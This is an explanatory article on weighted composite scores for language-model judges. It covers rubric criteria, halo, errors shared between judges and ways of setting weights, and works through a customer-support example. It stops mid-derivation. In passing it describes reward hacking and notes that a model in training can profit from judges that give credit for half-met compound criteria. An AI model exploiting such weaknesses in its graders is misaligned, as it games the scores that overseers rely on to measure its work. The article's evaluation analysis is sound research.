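# Composite scoring with weighted criteria in automated judgements

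## What a weighted composite score is and what it replaces

A weighted composite score is a number that a fixed formula computes from several other scores. Each of those scores rates one property of an item, called a criterion, and each criterion has a weight that sets its share of the total. Teachers use composite scores to mark essays, and lenders use them to assess loan applicants. In the last few years, developers have also begun to grade the output of language models this way, usually with a second language model doing the scoring.

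A language model can serve as a judge because grading is a task with text as input and output. The developer writes a prompt containing the item, the instructions for assessing it and the required output format, and a few lines of code extract the grade from the model's output. Developers use these grades to compare versions of a product, select training examples, or decide whether an item is released directly or reviewed by a person first.

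The shortest grading prompt, such as "Rate this reply from 1 to 10", asks for a single overall score, or holistic verdict. A capable model returns a plausible number, but the developer can't see how the model reached it. If the reply was accurate but rude, the developer doesn't know how much the model counted the rudeness against the accuracy. Asking for a written explanation is of limited help. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who describe an open-source framework for this kind of grading in *Autorubric*, warn that language models' explanations are rationalisations after the fact and don't replace human review.

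The other design splits the work. The developer writes a rubric, the full list of criteria with their scales and weights. The judge scores each criterion separately, and ordinary arithmetic does the rest:

S = Σ wₖxₖ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K

Here K is the number of criteria, xₖ is the score on criterion k, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and wₖ is its weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the composite score S also lies between 0 and 1. Without the rescaling, a criterion marked out of 100 would dominate one marked out of 4, almost regardless of the weights.

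*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for criteria that the judge marks only as met or unmet, so S is the share of the total weight that the item has earned. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) allows negative weights for behaviour to avoid and limits the result to between 0 and 1. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric judges typically give every criterion the same weight, 1/K, which makes S a plain average. Other aggregation rules are possible, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the sum as the default.

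### The running example

Suppose a company uses a language model to draft replies to customer-support messages. A judge marks each draft from 0 to 4 on four criteria: accuracy (weight 0.40), completeness (0.25), policy compliance (0.25) and tone (0.10). A program divides each mark by 4 and combines the results into a weighted composite score. Drafts that score at least 0.78 go out at once, and the rest wait for a human reviewer.

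A customer wants a refund for headphones, and there are three draft replies. Draft A is accurate and follows company policy, but it is rather curt and answers only half of what the customer asked. Draft B is warm, thorough and within policy, but it gets some facts wrong. Draft C is accurate, complete and friendly, but it promises a refund that the policy forbids.

For Draft A, with marks of 4, 2, 4 and 2, the sum is

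S = 0.40 × 4/4 + 0.25 × 2/4 + 0.25 × 4/4 + 0.10 × 2/4 = 0.400 + 0.125 + 0.250 + 0.050 = 0.825.

The table gives the same working for all three, with the judge's mark first and its contribution to the composite after it.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 4 → 0.400 | 2 → 0.200 | 4 → 0.400 |
| Completeness | 0.25 | 2 → 0.125 | 4 → 0.250 | 4 → 0.250 |
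| Policy compliance | 0.25 | 4 → 0.250 | 4 → 0.250 | 0 → 0.000 |
| Tone | 0.10 | 2 → 0.050 | 4 → 0.100 | 4 → 0.100 |
| Composite score | 1.00 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Outcome at 0.78 | | sent | sent | held for review |

Draft B goes out despite half marks for accuracy because full marks elsewhere make up for them, an effect called compensation. Draft C breaks company policy outright and misses the threshold by only 0.03.

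The example is close to real practice. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a way to grade an automated agent that handles a frustrated customer's refund. A language model checks for empathy, a clear explanation and grounding in the refund policy, while code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to 100 or less. Under the guide's approach, developers can combine such checks by weighting them and setting a passing threshold, by requiring every check to pass, or by some mixture of the two. A criterion score can therefore come from ordinary code, which can count words or look up an order number more cheaply and reliably than a language model can.

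Composite scores are attractive because people expect to be able to trace a decision to its parts, and to change decisions by editing numbers instead of prompts. Draft B lost 0.20, all on accuracy, and Draft C lost 0.25, all on policy, so a reviewer who opens the file knows where to look first. If the company no longer wants drafts like B to go out, it can raise the weight on accuracy to 0.50 and cut completeness to 0.15. Draft B then scores 0.75 and waits for review, while the outcomes for A and C don't change. The evaluation-software company Arize builds its composite evaluator around the same two ideas. The tool stores every sub-score so that users can audit the total, and its documentation calls the table of weights "the only knob".

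The first promise has a limit. A decision can be traced only as far as the criterion scores. The judge's reason for giving Draft B a 2 for accuracy is as hidden as the reason for any holistic verdict, though it concerns a narrower question.

### The trade-offs inside a holistic verdict

This matters because language models in 2024 did not weigh criteria the way their users do. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges compare chatbots' answers with those of a baseline model, both overall and on each of five criteria: completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the chatbots, the correlation between the style score and the overall score averaged 0.999 over four judges, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

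Those correlations don't show whether style drove the verdict or a good general impression raised the style score, a fault known as halo. A second experiment gives better evidence because the researchers altered the answers themselves. They changed one important fact in each of the best-scoring chatbot's answers, and its score fell by 13%. Then they had a model rewrite the original answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone, with instructions to leave the facts alone, and the score fell by 96%. The two changes weren't equal in size, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error affected one fact. Even so, a support manager would be unlikely to choose to penalize sarcasm that much more than a factual error.

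In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 21 judges newer than those in the earlier experiments, using 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge picked an overall winner and, in separate calls, compared the two responses on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. The researchers excluded two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses. Among the other 19, pairs of judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, the judges split 8 to 11 on which of two home-workout plans was better, although all 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found the other one more insightful.

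Cao and colleagues then estimated, for each judge, the attribute weights that best predicted its overall choices. Refitting on another part of the same judge's data gave nearly the same weights, but the weights differed considerably between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the earlier Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A company that moves its holistic judge to a newer model may therefore change the judge's trade-offs between attributes without intending to.

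Putting the criteria in the prompt while still asking for one verdict gives less control than it seems to. For one small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, adding a rubric to the prompt improved agreement with the reference labels (the human, AI or benchmark verdicts that the researchers took as the standard) but moved the judge's fitted weights further from the target weights. Freezing the attribute judgements and learning new weights for them from the reference labels worked more directly. Average agreement on unseen pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

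This is the best evidence so far that separating the scores from the weights can help, but it has limitations. One dataset with obvious differences in style inflated the gain, which drops to about 4 points without it. The judges compared pairs, whereas the support company needs a score for a single draft. Average agreement was high, but when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. Accuracy has the largest weight in the running example, so some of the disagreement between judges would carry over into the composite score.

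A composite score has a fixed set of weights, but a holistic verdict may not. Rao and Callison-Burch worked with 1,240 chemistry exam answers that teaching assistants had marked criterion by criterion, in a dataset that lacked the criterion weights. A regression on the assistants' marks recovered the weights, which were close to whole numbers, and accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in marks on three of the four questions. Cao and colleagues' fitted weights for 87 attributes predicted about 82% of the language models' overall choices. The two figures measure different things, but the fixed weighting still failed to reproduce nearly a fifth of the models' choices.

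### Where the method comes from

Decision analysts call the formula the weighted sum model, or simple additive weighting. It is the simplest method of multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research that compares options on several criteria at once. Researchers were publishing on it by the 1950s. Public statisticians use it to rank countries by qualities such as competitiveness or sustainable development. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) sets out the steps: developing a theoretical framework, choosing variables, normalising, weighting and aggregating them, then testing the result for robustness. Building a rubric for a language model involves similar steps.

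Composite scores are also used for prediction. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces points-based risk scores back at least to Burgess's work on parole, which gave each prisoner between 0 and 21 points and used them to estimate the chance of success after release. The Apgar score for newborns followed in 1952. CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for a past stroke. Doctors can add up the points in their heads and see what would change the total. Lenders liked scorecards for the same reason. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) quotes a credit-scoring text that praises them because the user needs "just addition".

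Much of the appeal of composite scores for language models comes from their similarity to these medical scores, but the comparison is not quite sound. Anyone can check whether a patient is over 75, while a 2 out of 4 for tone is itself the output of a model. Doctors also eventually find out who had a stroke, whereas a support team may never learn whether a reply was good.

The word "rubric" comes from education, as does the distinction between holistic rubrics, which give one overall mark, and analytic rubrics, which score each dimension separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adopts this distinction and adds atomic rubrics, which are made up of yes-or-no statements. The support example uses an analytic rubric. According to the survey, early evaluation of language models relied largely on holistic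 judgements, and explicit criteria came in around 2023, as models became good enough to apply them. Rubrics have since grown in scale. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria.

From 2025, rubrics also came into use for training models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to the same prompt, a judge gives each one a score that serves as its reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score needs to measure the right thing, because training can raise it without improving the answers, a failure called reward hacking.

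*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs in this setting. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled them essential, important, optional or pitfall. In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula combined the results, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge read the same criteria and labels and returned a single rating from 1 to 10. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on each kind of reward.

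The implicit version performed best overall. It beat a judge with no rubric by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, so writing the criteria down helped, but adding them up by formula did not help further. Gunjal and colleagues describe the fixed sums as easier to interpret and control, but also brittle and hard to tune. But they set the four weights by hand, so the experiment tested those particular weights as well as the design. Cao and colleagues, who learned their weights from labelled examples, beat rubric prompts on three of four judges and nearly tied on the fourth.

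## Write the criteria and score each one separately

A criterion is useful in a weighted sum only if the judge can score it without first deciding how good the whole item is. Education researchers have long written criteria like this, and Rao and Callison-Burch drew on three of their principles for Autorubric. Each criterion should measure one property. Its levels should describe what a reader can see in the text, so "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" works better than "demonstrates excellent research". The criterion should also measure what the designer cares about, not something easier to count, such as length.

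For *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) set further rules for the experts who wrote the rubrics. Each criterion had to be self-contained, so that the judge could apply it without seeing the reference answer. "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" meets this rule, but "Calculates the length of side AB" does not, because the judge would have to solve the geometry itself or accept any number. No two criteria could reward the same thing, and together they had to cover the whole of an ideal answer. The team then tried the rubrics on several judge models and rewrote the criteria on which judges repeatedly reported low confidence.

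### Taking a compound criterion apart

Suppose the support company had first worded its accuracy criterion like this: "The reply is accurate and stays within the refund policy." The judge must give one mark from 0 to 4 for two properties, and the wording doesn't explain how to combine them. A judge that averages them would give Draft B, which has some wrong facts but breaks no policy, a 3 instead of a 2. B's composite score rises from 0.800 to 0.900 and overtakes A's. Draft C falls from 0.750 to 0.550, because the forbidden refund now costs it marks under accuracy as well as under policy compliance. A judge that takes the lower of the two properties would leave B at 0.800 and cut C to 0.350. Nobody reading the table of weights could tell which of these the judge had done. (A model in training can also profit from judges that give credit for half-met compound criteria.)

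The company can fix this by separating the properties and describing the levels.

| Criterion | Wording | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Statements about the order, the product and delivery match the order record and the product page. | 4: no errors. 3: one error that wouldn't affect what the customer does. 2: errors that could mislead the customer, but the main answer is right. 1: the main answer is wrong. 0: almost nothing is right. |
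| Policy compliance | The reply promises only what the refund policy allows. | 4: the policy allows every promise. 0: it forbids at least one. |

The judge can check these only if its prompt includes the order record, the product page and the policy. The rubric also needs a rule for errors that fit more than one criterion. A reply that misquotes the refund policy could still lose marks twice, so the company might decide to score any statement about what it will do for the customer only under policy compliance.

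Overlapping criteria can also credit the same merit twice, as the chemistry exam answers in the Autorubric experiments suggest. On a question about ionization energies, one criterion is worth two points for fully explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy, and another is worth one point for partially explaining it. The teaching assistants evidently treated these as alternatives, because the weights add up to about 8.9 points but the best students got 7.9, the total without the point for a partial explanation. But the wording doesn't rule out awarding both, and a full explanation is arguably also a partial one.

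The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, agreed with the assistants on the partial-explanation criterion for only 15.6% of 32 answers, but it agreed more than 80% of the time on five of the question's other seven criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the judge tended to give credit for partial explanations where the assistants gave none. In some of those cases, the judge probably gave a full explanation the partial credit as well, which would raise its score from two points to three. A single criterion worth 0, 1 or 2 points would prevent this double credit.

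### Yes-or-no criteria and graded scales

The rewritten policy criterion is a yes-or-no question because a reply either makes a forbidden promise or doesn't. Tone comes in degrees, so a scale suits it better. The usual evidence that judges get yes-or-no criteria right more often is misleading, though designers often prefer such criteria for this apparent accuracy.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested the two formats on CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations. Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label on 87.0% of conversations for factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On the four graded criteria, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. The yes-or-no criterion was also easier to guess, since calling every conversation accurate would have been right 72% of the time, while always choosing the most common level on the graded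 criteria would have been right only 27% to 36% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.642 for factual accuracy. For naturalness, a graded criterion, it was 0.719, using a version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, and a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels. Still, the results give no reason to turn every criterion into a yes-or-no question.

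The format also affects how much a scoring mistake changes the composite score. For the support company, a one-level mistake changes the composite by 0.025 on tone and by 0.10 on accuracy, while a wrong answer on the yes-or-no policy criterion changes it by 0.25. Even a one-level mistake on tone can change the outcome. Draft B scores 0.800, so a 3 for tone instead of a 4 would lower it to 0.775, just below the threshold.

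Some criteria can fail in two opposite ways. The length criterion in CHARM-100, for example, has the options "too brief", "too verbose" and "just right". The judge caught 70% of the replies that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long. A designer who looked only at the overall accuracy of 81.0% would miss this weakness. Two yes-or-no criteria, one for "too brief" and one for "too verbose", would expose it.

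A criterion may also not apply. If a customer only asks for the opening hours, the refund policy is irrelevant. Autorubric lets the judge answer that it can't assess a criterion. By default, the formula then leaves that criterion out and divides by the remaining weight. For the support company, dropping policy compliance would raise accuracy's share from 0.40 to 0.40/0.75, or 0.53. The designer could instead award zero or partial credit, but should choose before scoring begins, because each option gives a different total.

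### Fixed rubrics and rubrics for each question

The support company uses the same four criteria for every message. A fixed rubric takes little work to write and keeps scores comparable, so the company can see whether tone has got worse since last month. But its wording has to be general, so it can include completeness as a criterion but can't list what each customer wanted to know.

A rubric written for one question can be much more specific. ResearcherBench, a test of AI research assistants that Rao and Callison-Burch also used, has 65 questions and 931 yes-or-no criteria, or about 14 per question. But writing such rubrics takes a lot of work. Patel and colleagues spent about 11 person-hours on each problem, including writing and reviewing the problem, the answer and the rubric. No company can do that for each customer message. A language model can write the criteria instead, as one did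 for Gunjal and colleagues' training prompts, but then somebody has to check the criteria as well as the scores.

A rubric can combine task-specific checks with fixed criteria. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave each of 70 management-consulting tasks its own list of yes-or-no checks, 14.9 on average, and added five criteria that applied to every task. The support company could keep its four criteria but have a model list the customer's questions before the judge marks completeness. The completeness mark would then be the share of those questions that the reply answers. Draft A answers half of them, so it would get 2 out of 4, and a reviewer could see which ones it missed.

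### Halo and the case for separate calls

Well-worded criteria don't guarantee independent scores. A judge that likes Draft B's warmth and thoroughness may give it a 3 for accuracy when the facts deserve a 2. This is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in human ratings in 1920. It is hard to spot in a composite score because B's extra mark counts as accuracy.

Halo also removes one of the benefits of having several criteria, which is that random errors partly cancel out. Suppose four equally weighted marks each have a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, the error in their average has a standard deviation of σ/2. If every pair of errors has correlation r, it is

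σ × √((1 + 3r)/4),

which comes to 0.84σ when r = 0.6. At that level of correlation, four criteria are hardly more reliable than one.

The usual remedy is to score each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge doesn't see its other scores. Autorubric does this by default, and its standard prompt also tells the judge not to let the item's overall quality affect the verdict. The judge still reads the whole item in every call, though, so it can form the same impression each time.

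*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) measured how much separate calls help, though its main results concern how harshly judges mark and how new versions change their marks. The study was a pre-registered audit, so Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve language models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies, giving all five marks in one call.

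Good writers tend to do well on everything, so marks on different competencies would correlate even without halo. To isolate halo, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicted each mark from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli then subtracted these predictions from the marks and measured halo as the average correlation between the remainders for different competencies. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges.

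When six of the cheaper judges marked each competency in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six showed less halo. The drop is large, but Sunkavalli added this test after the pre-registration and describes it as exploratory. Less halo also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate marks, because separate calls could lower the correlation partly by adding unrelated random noise to each mark.

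The audit's first result didn't hold up when it suggested that language models show more halo than trained people. The pre-registered analysis compared the judges' average of 0.264 on the Brazilian essays with 0.148 for human raters on a set of English essays, but the essays, languages and rubrics all differed. Sunkavalli then had the judges mark the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed the models and humans together.

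On the first group of essays, the judges' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second group it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more halo than the worse human rater on either group. This doesn't prove that models are better, because the measure was very sensitive to how the analysis was set up. When Sunkavalli analysed the human raters without the models, their values were only 0.00 to 0.26. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved.

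### Why correlation alone doesn't prove halo

If scores on two criteria nearly always rise and fall together, that may suggest halo but doesn't establish it, as the consulting benchmark shows. Three AI research agents each attempted all 70 tasks, and former consultants marked the 210 attempts from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format. A senior consultant had reviewed the rubric to remove overlap, but every pair of criteria was still clearly correlated, from 0.45 for data integrity and format to 0.74 for data integrity and execution.

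Asthana and colleagues conclude that the five criteria probably reflect two or three underlying qualities. Some of that overlap could be a halo effect, this time in human experts, but there are also explanations that don't involve grader bias. An agent that copies the wrong revenue figure will often get the calculation wrong as well, so data integrity and execution scores should be correlated. Complete failures also lower every score at once. OpenAI's o3-deep-research received zeros on only seven attempts, and each of those attempts scored zero on all five criteria. Those scores were correct if the agent produced nothing usable on those tasks.

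Experiments can separate these explanations better than correlations can. The company could take 50 drafts and change only one fact in each. If the judge then lowers its marks for tone as well as accuracy, it is showing a halo effect. Feuer and colleagues used the same approach when they altered facts and tone separately, though they looked at the overall verdict. It also helps to include drafts that are good on one criterion and bad on another. CHARM-100 has replies that are wrong but naturally written and others that are correct but robotic, so a judge that relies on a general impression will get one of the two criteria wrong.

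Real correlation between criteria affects how much each one counts in the total, so the designer has to allow for it when setting the weights, even though it isn't a fault in the judge.

### Errors that several judges share

Scoring each criterion in a separate call deals with errors that spread between criteria, but does much less about errors that different judges make on the same criterion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected 5,003 pairs of one item and one criterion from nine human-labelled datasets. They gave the pairs to three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and to Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

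The language models judged the criteria in two ways, one at a time or all at once with a separate verdict on each. The main conclusions were similar in both modes. Jev's accuracy differed significantly from a language model's in 8 of 27 comparisons when the criteria were judged one at a time, and in 7 of 27 when they were judged together. On all seven panels with graded criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels in both modes. The study didn't measure halo, so it doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result, but it suggests that separate calls leave other important errors in place.

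Judging one criterion at a time costs more than judging whole rubrics, but the cost rises less than the number of calls does. It was about 1.8 times as high for the OpenAI and Google models and about 1.2 times as high for DeepSeek's.

To see whether the judges made the same mistakes, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven graded panels, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these pairs, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The researchers estimated that this figure would be 50.3% if the judges erred independently, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer on other pairs with the same criterion and label. In whole-rubric mode, the models repeated 96.8% of the errors.

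These were Jev's most confident errors, so the figure doesn't describe errors in general. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models still repeated more of them than expected on all seven graded panels, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six and by 9 on the seventh. Some of the confident errors may come from debatable labels. Of the 72 on panels with several human raters, 62 were on pairs where the raters disagreed.

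On six of the seven graded panels, Jev and all three language models marked lower than the humans on average. On a panel of essays by English learners, 36.3% of pairs had human labels in the top two of five levels, but Jev and the language models each put at most 4.2% there. This may be because the human raters followed conventions that weren't in the criteria about what deserves a 4 or a 5.

Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, and one result counts against it. Given the same criteria, a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, matched the essay labels exactly 51.0% of the time, compared with 51.4% when the researchers checked each human rater against the others. The wording was evidently sufficient for at least one classifier, though nobody has explained why.

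Using marked examples to convey such conventions has modest benefits. On the chemistry answers, giving Gemini-3-Flash five examples per criterion raised its agreement with the teaching assistants from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 verdicts. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but introduced 32 new errors. On CHARM-100, removing the examples made two models slightly worse and a third slightly better.

Shared errors also limit what a designer can learn by comparing judges. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash apply the 931 ResearcherBench criteria to reports from three research systems, and grouped the results by each criterion's weight in the benchmark.

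| Weight of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |
| All | 2,793 | 78.5% | 0.532 |

The judges agreed at least as well on the core criteria as on the least important ones, but they still split on nearly a fifth of the core criteria. For the best of the three systems, the kappa on core criteria was only 0.314. The judges also disagreed more often on verdicts that called for critical analysis (27.9%) than on verdicts overall (21.5%).

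All these figures measure agreement between two language models. Such models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't show how often either was right. The support company needs a sample of drafts that people have scored on each criterion, especially accuracy, which has the largest weight.

### Does splitting the score make it more accurate?

Separate scores are easier to inspect than a holistic verdict, but their total may not agree better with human judgement. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, compared the two designs on a web search task in which an LLM rates a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. The method scores each passage for exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit in four separate calls. In one version, a further call reads the passage and the four marks and gives a final rating. The other version is a composite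 score with equal weights, in which a program adds up the marks and converts the total to a rating. Totals of 10 to 12 become a 3, 7 to 9 a 2, 5 or 6 a 1, and anything lower a 0.

The main test was whether the ratings put competing search engines in the same order as human ratings did. In a public competition in July 2024, the version with the final call came first on one measure of rank correlation, with 0.9919. The runner-up scored 0.9914, and Farzi and Dietz treat differences of up to 0.005 as ties. The winner used a small model, Llama 3 8B, while some of its rivals used much larger ones, so the result still favours the method. But the version that added up the marks scored 0.9870 and came seventh.

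Farzi and Dietz made a fairer comparison by also running single-prompt methods on the same models. They tested nine combinations of three models and three datasets, using Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two rankings put a pair in the same order. Adding up the four marks beat UMBRELA, a well-known holistic prompt, in six of the nine combinations. However, the best of the study's three holistic prompts also beat the sum in six. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results favours the holistic prompts, but the comparison suggests that the choice of prompt matters about as much as the decision to split the score. The advantage over UMBRELA was most consistent with the smallest model, so a company using a stronger judge may gain less.

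A single criterion often did as well as all four. With Llama 3 8B on the competition data, topicality alone had a tau of 0.955, compared with 0.952 for the full method of four marks and a final call. On the 2020 dataset, exactness, coverage and contextual fit each beat the full method, with taus of about 0.91 compared with 0.87. Some of the benefit may therefore come from asking a clearer question rather than from combining several answers.

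The rankings were good even though many individual ratings were inaccurate. On 4,412 pairs of queries and passages, the four-criterion method with a final call gave the same rating as the human judges only 39% of the time. It was off by one level on another 38% and by two or three on the rest, and 92.2% of those larger errors were too high. Rating all the search engines too high by a similar amount does little harm to a ranking. But the support company compares each draft with a fixed threshold, so a judge that rates too high will release bad drafts.

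Other evidence is similarly split. Cao and colleagues improved agreement with reference labels by learning weights for separate attribute judgements, but the holistic verdicts did not have the benefit of that learning. Gunjal and colleagues found that a single rating based on a written rubric worked slightly better as a training reward than a sum with hand-set weights. Splitting the score seems most likely to improve accuracy when the judge is weak or when human labels are available to fit the weights.

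The support company can test this on its own drafts with little effort. Using a few hundred drafts that people have already marked, it should check whether the composite or a holistic verdict from an equally careful prompt agrees better with those marks. It should also test the accuracy score alone, since the other three criteria may add less than their weights suggest.

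## Set the weights and check what they do

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is the rate of exchange between their criteria. The support company gives accuracy a weight of 0.40 and tone a weight of 0.10, so one mark of accuracy is worth four marks of tone. In general, if the score on criterion i falls by one unit, the score on criterion j must rise by wᵢ/wⱼ units to keep the composite unchanged. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a statistical study of country and university league tables, uses this ratio to infer how important the designers of an index meant each part to be.

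Draft B scores two marks lower than Draft A on accuracy, which lowers its total by 0.20. It scores two marks higher on both completeness and tone, which adds 0.125 and 0.05. Draft A therefore finishes ahead by 0.025, and anyone who thinks B is the better reply disagrees with how the weights trade accuracy against completeness and tone.

The rates depend on the scales as well as the weights. Suppose the judge never marks tone below 2, so the company rewrites the levels and an old 2 becomes a 0. The weight stays at 0.10, but the step from curt to friendly is now worth 0.10 instead of 0.05. Draft A's composite falls from 0.825 to 0.775, and the reply waits for review. Something similar can happen when a program rescales each criterion by the lowest and highest scores in the data, because a new batch may have a different lowest score.

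### Ways to choose the weights

A team can give each member 100 points to divide among the criteria and then average the results. This is quick, but it tends to make people ask how important tone is in general, and that question has no definite answer until they know how bad and how good the tone can be.

Swing weighting, a standard technique in decision analysis, accounts for the range of each criterion's scale. Each person imagines a draft with the worst mark on every criterion and chooses the criterion they would most like to raise to the best mark. They give that change, or swing, 100 points and give the other swings points in proportion. Dividing each swing's points by the total gives the weights.

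A manager who had split the 100 points 40, 25, 25 and 10 might answer differently here. The swing on policy compliance runs from promising a forbidden refund to promising nothing forbidden, which could seem as valuable as the whole swing on accuracy. If the manager gives both of them 100 points, completeness 40 and tone 10, the weights become 0.40, 0.40, 0.16 and 0.04. Draft A then scores 0.90, Draft B still scores 0.80, and Draft C drops from 0.75 to 0.60. (The examples below keep the original weights.)

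Pairwise comparison breaks the task into smaller questions. For each pair of criteria, someone decides how many times more important one is than the other and enters the answer in a square table. Thomas Saaty developed this method in the 1970s as part of the analytic hierarchy process. Here is a table that the support manager might fill in, with the resulting weights in the last column.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Policy | Tone | Weight |
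|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Completeness | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Policy | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Tone | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.09 |

The answers don't quite fit together. Accuracy counts twice as much as completeness, and completeness three times as much as tone, so accuracy should count six times as much as tone. The manager said four. The method settles on a compromise of about 4.9 by finding weights w that satisfy

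A**w** = λ**w**,

where A is the table, **w** is the list of weights and λ is the largest number for which such a list exists. (In linear algebra, **w** is the principal eigenvector of A and λ its eigenvalue.) If the answers agreed perfectly, λ would equal K, the number of criteria. Contradictions push it higher, and in this table it is 4.021.

The consistency ratio turns the excess into a measure that people can compare across tables of different sizes:

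CR = [(λ − K)/(K − 1)] / RI,

where RI is the average value of the bracketed expression for tables filled in at random, about 0.90 for four criteria. The manager's ratio is 0.007/0.90, or 0.008. The usual rule is to accept a table if the ratio is no higher than 0.1, as Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, explain. If the manager had instead called tone four times as important as accuracy and left the other answers alone, the comparisons would run in a circle and the ratio would be about 0.55. A low ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another, so a manager with consistently poor judgement would also pass.

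A company with drafts that people have already approved or rejected can estimate the weights instead. A logistic regression models the probability of approval as

P = 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_K x_K)),

and, if none of b₁ to b_K is negative, dividing each of them by their sum gives weights for the composite. The weights will reproduce the trade-offs in past decisions, including any that the company would rather change.

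Such estimates are also unreliable when, as often happens, two criteria rise and fall together, because the data then contain little evidence about which one mattered. In an ordinary linear regression on two criteria with a correlation of 0.7, the standard errors of the weights are 1.4 times as large as they would be without the correlation. Bang and colleagues point out that language models' scores tend to cluster around the middle of the scale. They argue that this distorts regression weights and can undervalue a criterion that separates good texts from bad ones well.

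Their own method, UniScore, combines fitting with pairwise comparison. It takes texts with very high and very low values of some outside signal, such as the number of votes a product review received, and has a small language model score both groups on each criterion. It then measures how much the two groups' scores differ on each criterion using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Differences between these distances fill in the comparison table in place of people's opinions. Bang and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews and texts related to depression, and say its predictive power is comparable to that of other approaches.

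The support company should be wary of this kind of weight. If one draft in 400 breaks policy, and every such draft lands in the worst 5%, only one in 20 drafts in that group would break policy. The two distributions for policy compliance would look almost the same, so the criterion would get a low weight however much a forbidden refund costs.

### The dispute over equal weights

Fitting the weights may be unnecessary. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that equal weights often predict nearly as well as fitted ones. His examples included predicting students' grades and psychiatric diagnoses. He put the predictors on a common scale, gave each the right sign and added them up. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample used to fit them. When the sample is small, this can reduce accuracy on new cases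 by as much as the better weighting improves it.

There is also a mathematical reason. Suppose the support company's four criteria have equally spread, uncorrelated scores. The correlation between a composite with equal weights and one with the weights w is then

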